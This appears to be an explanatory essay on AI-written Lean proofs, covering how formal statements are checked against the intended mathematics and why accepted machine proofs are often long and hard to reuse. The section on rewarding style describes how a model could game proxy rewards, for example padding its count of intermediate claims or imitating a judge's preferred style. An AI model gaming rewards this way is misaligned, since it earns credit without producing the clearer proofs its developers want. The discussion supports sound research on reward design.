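In 2026, OpenAI announced that it had settled a long-standing question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* reports that the company published a Lean proof with a 166-page paper and took 17 hours to verify the result in Lean. Cook describes this as vastly faster than formalizing the paper by hand. He does not say who compared the formal statement with the original question, and the 17 hours spent in Lean are not evidence that anyone did.

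To check that a formal theorem states the intended result, an outside reviewer has to read the theorem, every definition it uses and every definition those use in turn, but not the whole proof. For Navier–Stokes, these include the definition of a solution. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) point out that a solution of a partial differential equation can be classical or one of several kinds of weak solution. Papers do not always make clear which kind is meant, because specialists know the conventions.

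Their own dataset, AnnalsChallenge, has a documented review. Over ten months, the team wrote Lean statements of the main results of 50 papers from the Annals of Mathematics, a leading journal. They checked each statement for missing hypotheses and special cases, asked the papers' authors about unclear points, and then ran several AI audits. They published the statements without proofs so that others' systems could try to prove them. By October 2, 2026, 40 of the 50 statements had accepted proofs. Because a separate team had written the statements beforehand, prover developers could not make the task easier by choosing a weaker theorem.

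### Checking the statement

Lean can settle a question about meaning only if the question is stated formally, such as whether one formal statement implies another. A person or a model has to compare a formal statement with the original words, and both can make mistakes.

**Expert review.** The AI audits of AnnalsChallenge found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements, which specialists had already written and reviewed. Browning and colleagues confirmed the findings by hand and corrected the statements before release. For 7 other papers, the audits found that the published theorem was false as written because it omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one. One paper did not exclude a case in which a logarithm in its bound is zero. The team corrected such theorems to match what the authors presumably meant, so an expert reviewer sometimes has to depart from the published wording to capture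 the intended theorem.

FormalConjectures, a public collection of mostly open problems stated in Lean, needs continuing correction. Browning and colleagues count 511 merged fixes for wrong statements, out of 3,604 statements in total. These figures don't give an exact error rate, because one statement may need several fixes and others may contain undiscovered errors.

One way to check a Lean statement is to have one model translate it back into English and another compare the result with the original problem. Ospanov and colleagues tested this method on Herald's translations of MiniF2F problems. With up to 128 attempts per problem, the automatic check passed 97.5%, while Lean experts accepted 62.7%. For Kimina's translations, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%. The experts looked only at the first translation that compiled, so part of the gap may come from judging different translations. But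 Ospanov and colleagues also saw the comparing model dismiss small differences that changed the meaning.

With one attempt per problem, the same method was too strict. It passed 58.6% of Kimina's translations, while the experts accepted 88.1%. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that more attempts give the judge more chances to approve a bad translation.

**Equivalence proofs.** If a trusted formal statement already exists, a program can try to prove the new version from it and vice versa. The kernel checks both proofs, so nobody has to judge whether the wordings match. The program must stop Lean from using unrelated theorems, however. Otherwise any two true theorems would count as equivalent, because each could be proved without using the other.

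Poiroux and colleagues built such a program, called BEq+, and tested it on 3,752 human-labeled pairs of a problem and its machine translation. When BEq+ reported a match, the human label agreed 98.0% of the time. But it recognised only 48.3% of the faithful translations, because its fixed set of tactics often failed to find a proof. A failure to prove equivalence is therefore weak evidence that two statements differ. The method also depends on the trusted version being right, and nearly a third of ProofNet's reference statements were wrong.

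**Proving the negation.** A prover can test a statement for defects by looking for a counterexample or trying to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. In the earlier examples, x = 0 refutes `one_div_never_zero`, and `linarith` shows that the hypotheses of `outside_roots` are contradictory. Lean verifies either result, so the defect is certain. Ammanamanchi and colleagues selected 20 problems with defects that Lean had confirmed and corrected them by hand. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions.

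This method cannot catch `has_max_swapped`, because that theorem is true. It also does not show where an error came from. ProverBench includes a problem about the equation x² + y² − 1 = 4xy whose printed solution swaps two variables, so even a perfect translation would be false. Someone has to decide whether to fix the Lean code or the problem.

An unexpectedly easy proof is another warning sign, as it was for problem 124. Browning and colleagues told their AI auditors to look for simple proofs as well as disproofs. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a person still has to decide whether the theorem should have been hard to prove.

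Language models can directly compare a problem's wording with its formal statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six kinds of error in 92 labeled problems. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its reports were correct. They recommend using such models to decide which statements people should read first, with people making the final decision.

The judge in *Beyond Compilation* agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 91.5% of a random sample. It rarely accepted a bad translation but rejected some good ones. Its reliability also depended on which model had produced the translation. Among the 54 statements from two models that the judge rejected, a later review by other language models found translation errors in only 4.

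*Fyan* (2026) tested a critic that grades each difference between a statement's text and its Lean version. The critic has a list of harmless conversions, such as rewriting a condition in an obviously equivalent form. On 300 statements from the ConsistencyCheck benchmark, it missed 46 unfaithful ones, each time because it classified a real difference as harmless. To measure this, the developers first had to recheck the benchmark's labels and changed 56 of the 300.

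## Accepted proofs that people cannot read or reuse

The accept signal gives every accepted proof of a statement the same reward, regardless of length. The tactic scores that Kim and Yun added don't distinguish between accepted proofs either. AlphaProof's penalty per tactic and time limits on checking favour short proofs, but neither measures whether a person can follow a proof or reuse any part of it.

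### One theorem, two proofs

Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026), in *ImProver 2*, print several theorems with two accepted proofs each. One theorem compares KD and KDB, two systems of modal logic (the logic of necessity and possibility), and states that KDB can prove everything KD can. The original proof, written by a person, is one line:

```lean
normal_weakerThan_of_subset $ by intro; aesop
```

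This cites a general lemma, that a system with all of another's axioms can prove everything the other can. `aesop`, an automated search tactic, then checks the axioms. The second proof comes from ImProver 2, a language model that rewrites proofs, here with the aim of adding intermediate claims. In outline, with simpler notation:

```lean
have h₁ : KD.axioms ⊆ KDB.axioms → KD ≤ KDB := by ...
have h₂ : KD.axioms ⊆ KDB.axioms := by ...
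exact h₁ h₂
```

The full version uses about ten tactics. `h₁` restates the general lemma for only these two systems, and an automated simplifier, `simp_all`, finishes the proof of `h₂`. A reader of the short proof learns to compare the axioms and cite the lemma, a method that works for many other pairs of systems. The long proof uses the same method, but the reader has to notice that `h₁` isn't specific to KD. Another proof in the paper, about KD5 and KD45, contains the same kind of restatement.

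Proofs produced by reinforcement learning can be very long. Seed-Prover's Lean proof of the first problem of the 2025 IMO has 4,357 lines and 16 times as many characters as the same proof written in natural language. Gu and colleagues describe many reinforcement-learning proofs as convoluted, full of redundant steps, or dependent on strong automation where a simple step would do. They blame the reward, which depends only on correctness.

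Long proofs are also more likely to break when the library changes. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) tried to compile several collections of Lean proofs against a recent version of mathlib. In three AI-written collections, the share of theorems that no longer compiled was 20% for sphere packing, 11% for Putnam solutions and 67% for IMO solutions. In Carleson, a research project written by people, 222 of 4,898 theorems (about 5%) no longer compiled. These collections date from different versions of Lean, so the comparison doesn't show that machine-written proofs are more likely to break than human ones.

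Developers can test for this kind of robustness directly. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) uses Lean Refactor Arena, a set of 60 tasks. Each task supplies a proof and a list of Lean versions that the rewritten proof must support.

### Shorter proofs and clearer proofs

A proof can be readable without being reusable, and vice versa. It is readable if a person can follow why the theorem is true. Reuse depends more on what its lemmas state, because anyone can cite a lemma without reading its proof.

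Gu and colleagues try to make proofs more readable by shortening them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, ProofOptimizer, to do this. They measure length in tokens of Lean code, a count that ignores comments and line breaks and does not penalise long names. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model reads a proof and writes eight possible replacements. If Lean accepts a replacement, the reward is the fraction by which it shortens the proof, so cutting 300 tokens to 75 gives a reward of 0.75. The reward is 0 if Lean rejects the replacement or if it is longer than the original. At test time, the system samples many replacements, keeps the shortest that Lean accepts, and repeats the process on that one.

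After eight rounds, the system had cut the average length of a set of MiniF2F proofs from 334 tokens to 75, and that of a set of Putnam proofs from 1,468 to 811. With many more samples, it also cut four of Seed-Prover's IMO proofs by 44% to 54%, but the shortened proof of the first problem still had 20,506 tokens.

Shortening made 22 of the 75 Putnam proofs more than 50% faster to check. A model trained on shortened proofs also scored about 2% higher on MiniF2F than one trained on the originals. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, argues in a presentation that compact proofs make better training data and therefore better provers.

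Some proofs became much slower to check, however, because checking every case by brute force took less code than a faster method. When Gu and colleagues minimised checking effort instead of length, no MiniF2F proof became slower, and the proofs were only slightly longer than before. They measured length, speed and value as training data, none of which requires a human reader.

Another pair of proofs from Ahuja and colleagues shows why a reader might prefer the longer version. The theorem says that something belongs to the product of two sets exactly when it is an ordered pair with its first part in one set and its second part in the other. The human proof handles the two directions separately. It first takes a member of the product apart and shows where each part belongs, then starts with two suitable parts and puts them together. When ImProver 2 shortened the proof, it replaced all of this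 with two automated tactics:

```lean
simp_all [cross, mem_inter_iff, vCross_spec,
  op_mem_converse_iff, op_inj] <;> aesop
```

This version shows which five definitions and lemmas are enough, but not which of them each direction needs. It may survive small changes to the library better than the human proof, since the search can find another proof. If it fails, though, there is no visible argument to repair.

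Ahuja and colleagues trained ImProver 2 separately for three goals: fewer tactics, more independent subproofs, and fewer library lemmas mentioned by name. They tested it on theorems from research projects and mathlib. The table gives the average improvement per proof from the best of 16 attempts. The original ImProver prompts GPT-4o instead of training its own model.

| System | Fewer tactics | More subproofs | Fewer named lemmas |
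|---|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model before training | 0.118 | 0.003 | 0.050 |
| Original ImProver | 0.355 | 0.088 | 0.047 |
| ImProver 2 | 0.330 | 0.143 | 0.206 |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning effort | 0.660 | 0.120 | 0.208 |
| The same GPT-5 with ImProver 2's extra context | 0.875 | 0.183 | 0.315 |

A length score of 0.330 means about one fewer tactic for every three proofs. ImProver 2 shortened only about one proof in eight. Mathlib's own proofs were shortened by an average of just 0.016 tactics, probably because they were already concise.

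Ahuja and colleagues call their measures proxies and say that they did not study what maintainers prefer. One measure, the count of named lemmas, can fall without the proof becoming less dependent on the library. In one example, the original proof names five lemmas and the rewritten one names two, because `simp_all` and `tauto` now do the logical rearrangement that the other three did. This leaves the reader with fewer names to look up. *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory* (2026) targets the load on human memory, which relates more directly to the reader.

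### Intermediate claims that save no work

Named intermediate claims can make a proof clearer, but machine-written proofs often contain many that are used only once or not at all. Aryal measured this in 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics and compared them with mathlib.

The measure is whether an intermediate claim makes the proof shorter. Suppose proving a claim takes 20 steps. If the rest of the proof uses the claim three times, stating it separately saves 40 steps, because its proof appears once instead of three times. If the rest uses it only once, stating it separately saves nothing and adds a little overhead. In OpenAI's library, 40% of the proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than they would have been without them, compared with 13% in mathlib.

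OpenAI's proofs also left in more repetition than mathlib's. Proving a repeated piece once and reusing it shortens a proof, and OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the shortening possible this way, compared with 73% for mathlib's. Automation explains part of this gap, because automated tactics write their own steps into the proof term. Among proofs that used no automation, the figures were 55% for OpenAI and 86% for mathlib.

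This evidence concerns reuse within a proof more than clarity. A claim that appears only once can still mark an important stage of the argument, and 74% of the intermediate claims in mathlib appear only once. Mathlib is also a demanding comparison, because reviewers polish its proofs before accepting them. The typical theorem took 18.5 steps in mathlib, 27 in OpenAI's library and 29 in a small sample of human research projects, so OpenAI's proofs were not unusually long for unpolished work. However, they stated about twice as many intermediate claims per step as the human research projects.

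### Whether provers reuse their own lemmas

A prover that saves its lemmas in a library could reuse them to solve later problems more easily. *LEGO-Prover* (2023) reported that a growing library helped a language model prove more MiniF2F problems in Isabelle. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined LEGO-Prover's published results and found very little reuse. The system had saved more than 20,000 lemmas, but none appeared by name in more than two solutions. A version that couldn't share lemmas between problems performed about as well.

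Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, repeated the test with newer models and distinguished between using a lemma once and reusing it. With GPT-4o mini, the system produced 189 accepted proofs over three runs. In 47 of them, the model's solution mentioned a library lemma. Only one lemma appeared by name in two solutions, and in one of those an automatic repair program replaced the faulty step that contained it. A search for lightly edited copies of lemmas also found no sign of reuse.

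The apparent benefit of the library came from extra computing. When both systems used GPT-4o, one LEGO-Prover attempt took about six times as much computing as an attempt by a simpler system. On a tenth of the MiniF2F test set, LEGO-Prover solved 29.2% of the problems and the simpler system 25.0% when both had 50 attempts. When LEGO-Prover was limited to about the same total computing as the simpler system, its score fell to 22.2%. These percentages come from only about 24 problems, but the simpler system also did as well or better in the other comparisons with equal computing.

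LEGO-Prover works by prompting existing models, so its results don't show what reinforcement learning would do. But the accept signal does little to encourage general lemmas. Suppose ten theorems each need a different special case of the same fact, and each special case takes five steps to prove, for a total of 50 steps. If the general lemma takes 15 steps to prove and each theorem then needs one step to cite it, the total is 25. But the first proof gets a reward of 1 whether it contains the general lemma or only the special case. The saving comes in the later proofs, and GRPO compares only attempts at the same theorem, so it doesn't credit the first proof for that saving.

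*DreamProver* (2026) claims more success with a permanent library that combines related lemmas and removes unhelpful ones. It notes that Seed-Prover, by contrast, keeps its lemmas only while working on one problem. Supporting a claim of more success would require counting how often later proofs use the saved lemmas and giving the comparison system the same computing budget, as Berlot-Attwell and colleagues did.

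### Cleaning up the sphere-packing proof

The sphere-packing project shows how much work can remain after Lean accepts a large AI-written proof. The sphere-packing problem is to find how densely equal spheres can fill a space, and Maryna Viazovska solved it for eight dimensions in 2016. In 2024, she and Sidharth Hariharan started the project to formalize her solution in Lean. They wanted a proof that others could read, maintain and reuse.

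In February 2026, Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc., finished the formal proof. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, report that Gauss took five days, working from the team's definitions and detailed plan. The project grew from about 20,000 lines to 80,000. Compressing and reorganising it then brought it down to 60,000, but this was harder than generating the proof.

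Hariharan and colleagues describe several faults in the code:

- Gauss introduced many small definitions with few or no supporting lemmas. People need such lemmas to use a definition without returning to its details each time.
- It repeated similar arguments where a person would usually have written one reusable lemma.
- Some of its proofs ran to hundreds of lines, which makes them slow to compile and hard to maintain.
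- It also proved trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2 and special cases of results already in mathlib.

Gauss proved at least one general result that the main theorem did not strictly need. The result concerns modular forms, the functions behind Viazovska's solution. The human team had already listed it in their plan, so we can infer little from this example about whether Gauss would have looked for a general result unprompted.

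The clean-up was unfinished when the team published its account. The team was also still working out how closely Gauss's proof followed the planned argument, because there was so much code. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) calls the formal proof on its own "close to worthless", because nobody doubted Viazovska's result. The participants had wanted to understand the result better and build a library for future work.

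### What mathlib asks of contributors

Mathlib's contribution guide permits AI-written code but asks contributors to say which tools they used and how. Contributors must understand everything the AI wrote and be able to vouch for all the code they submit. The guide warns that a submission can otherwise have negative value because it leaves the real work to others.

Results in Mathlib should be general, fit with the rest of the library, and be maintainable by volunteers as Lean changes. A proof that Lean accepts can fail all these requirements. According to Mathlib's guide, AI-written code fell short of the standard "by a large margin" as of March 2026. The guide discourages people from submitting AI-written code without learning Lean, because reviewing such code takes more effort than it is worth. The library already had a backlog of nearly 2,000 open submissions in September 2025.

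Several projects offer another place for such code. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by the blogger thequantummilkman, reports that Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin proposed a separate library called "merely true" to take AI-generated submissions away from mathlib. Lean Pool describes itself as sitting between mathlib and that proposal. It uses automatic style checks and language models instead of mathlib's human review, which lets it grow faster.

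Tau Ceti is an attempt to raise the quality of AI-written mathematics, including its reuse and generality. People set and review the plans, and AI systems write and maintain all the code. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are supporting it as an experiment. If it succeeds, it would weaken the case that people must write code by hand to meet a high standard.

### Rewarding style and reuse

A training program could add a reward for clarity or reuse to the accept signal, but that reward would rely on indirect measures. The accept signal directly measures whether the proof establishes the formal statement, provided that the kernel and the program around it work correctly. Proof length only roughly indicates whether people will understand a proof, and the other available measures have similar gaps.

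| Measure | Purpose | How a proof can score well without serving the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Few tokens or tactics | Less to read | One automated tactic replaces the argument |
| Few named library lemmas | Fewer results to look up | Automation uses the same lemmas without naming them |
| Many intermediate claims | A visible structure | The claims repeat the goal or a library lemma |
| Little checking time | A cheaper library to maintain | A faster method makes the argument harder to follow |
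| Frequent use of new lemmas | General results | The proof splits off a narrow lemma just to cite it |
| A model's rating for clarity | A proof that people understand | The proof imitates a style that the model prefers |

The count of intermediate claims is easy to exploit. In `squares_nonneg`, a model could restate the theorem as a claim, prove it with `positivity`, and then use the claim to close the goal. This would raise the count without explaining the proof any further. Ahuja and colleagues use extra rules to exclude trivial and duplicate claims, but acknowledge that debatable ones remain.

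Even a small style reward can have a large effect under GRPO. Suppose Lean accepts all four attempts at a theorem, and the two shorter proofs earn a bonus of 0.01. The rewards are 1.01, 1.01, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1.005 and a standard deviation of 0.005, so the shorter proofs get an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1. If one of the longer proofs had failed, the other three would have received almost the same advantage, about +0.6, because the reward gap between success and failure is much larger than the bonus.

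A tiny preference for short proofs thus becomes all that the model learns from easy theorems. Gu and colleagues avoid this amplification by not dividing by the standard deviation. In the example, the advantages would be only +0.005 and −0.005.

A person could judge clarity directly, but the result would depend on who judges, as it does when people approve individual steps. An expert may find a one-line proof clear because the omitted steps are familiar, while a student may need those steps. A language model could make such judgements with little human effort, and Ahuja and colleagues suggest using one to capture maintainers' preferences. But it would need data on those preferences to learn from, and it would be as open to exploitation as any other learned judge.

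### When a correct proof is enough

Many uses of a proof don't require anyone to read it. The Lean FRO's presentation describes a joint project to verify the Signal messaging protocol and its software in Lean. A user who wants to know that the software meets its specification gains nothing from an elegant proof, but the developers need to be able to repair or replace the proof when the software changes. Correctness alone is also valuable when a proof settles an open question, which the sphere-packing project did not do because the answer was already known.

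A checked proof can also serve as a first draft. Rewriting an argument in ordinary prose may introduce an unnoticed mistake, but Lean's kernel checks every new version of a proof. Systems like ProofOptimizer can therefore try risky changes and discard any that fail. While ImProver 2 was being trained to use fewer named lemmas, the share of test theorems for which it produced an accepted rewrite fell from 75% to 46%. The failed attempts did no harm because the original proofs were still available.

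Even in a large clean-up, people can safely replace the main theorem's proof and reorganise the lemmas behind it, because the kernel checks the new proof. This works as long as the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses keep the same meaning. But turning a special case into a general lemma requires a new statement. The kernel can check the lemma's proof, but not whether the lemma is general enough to be useful or fits well with the rest of the library.

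Someone also has to rewrite the code after success is announced. According to Avigad, the leaders of the sphere-packing project worried that if Math, Inc. claimed success, there would be no incentive left to improve the code. The company agreed to share the credit and promised to help revise the code to the project's standards.
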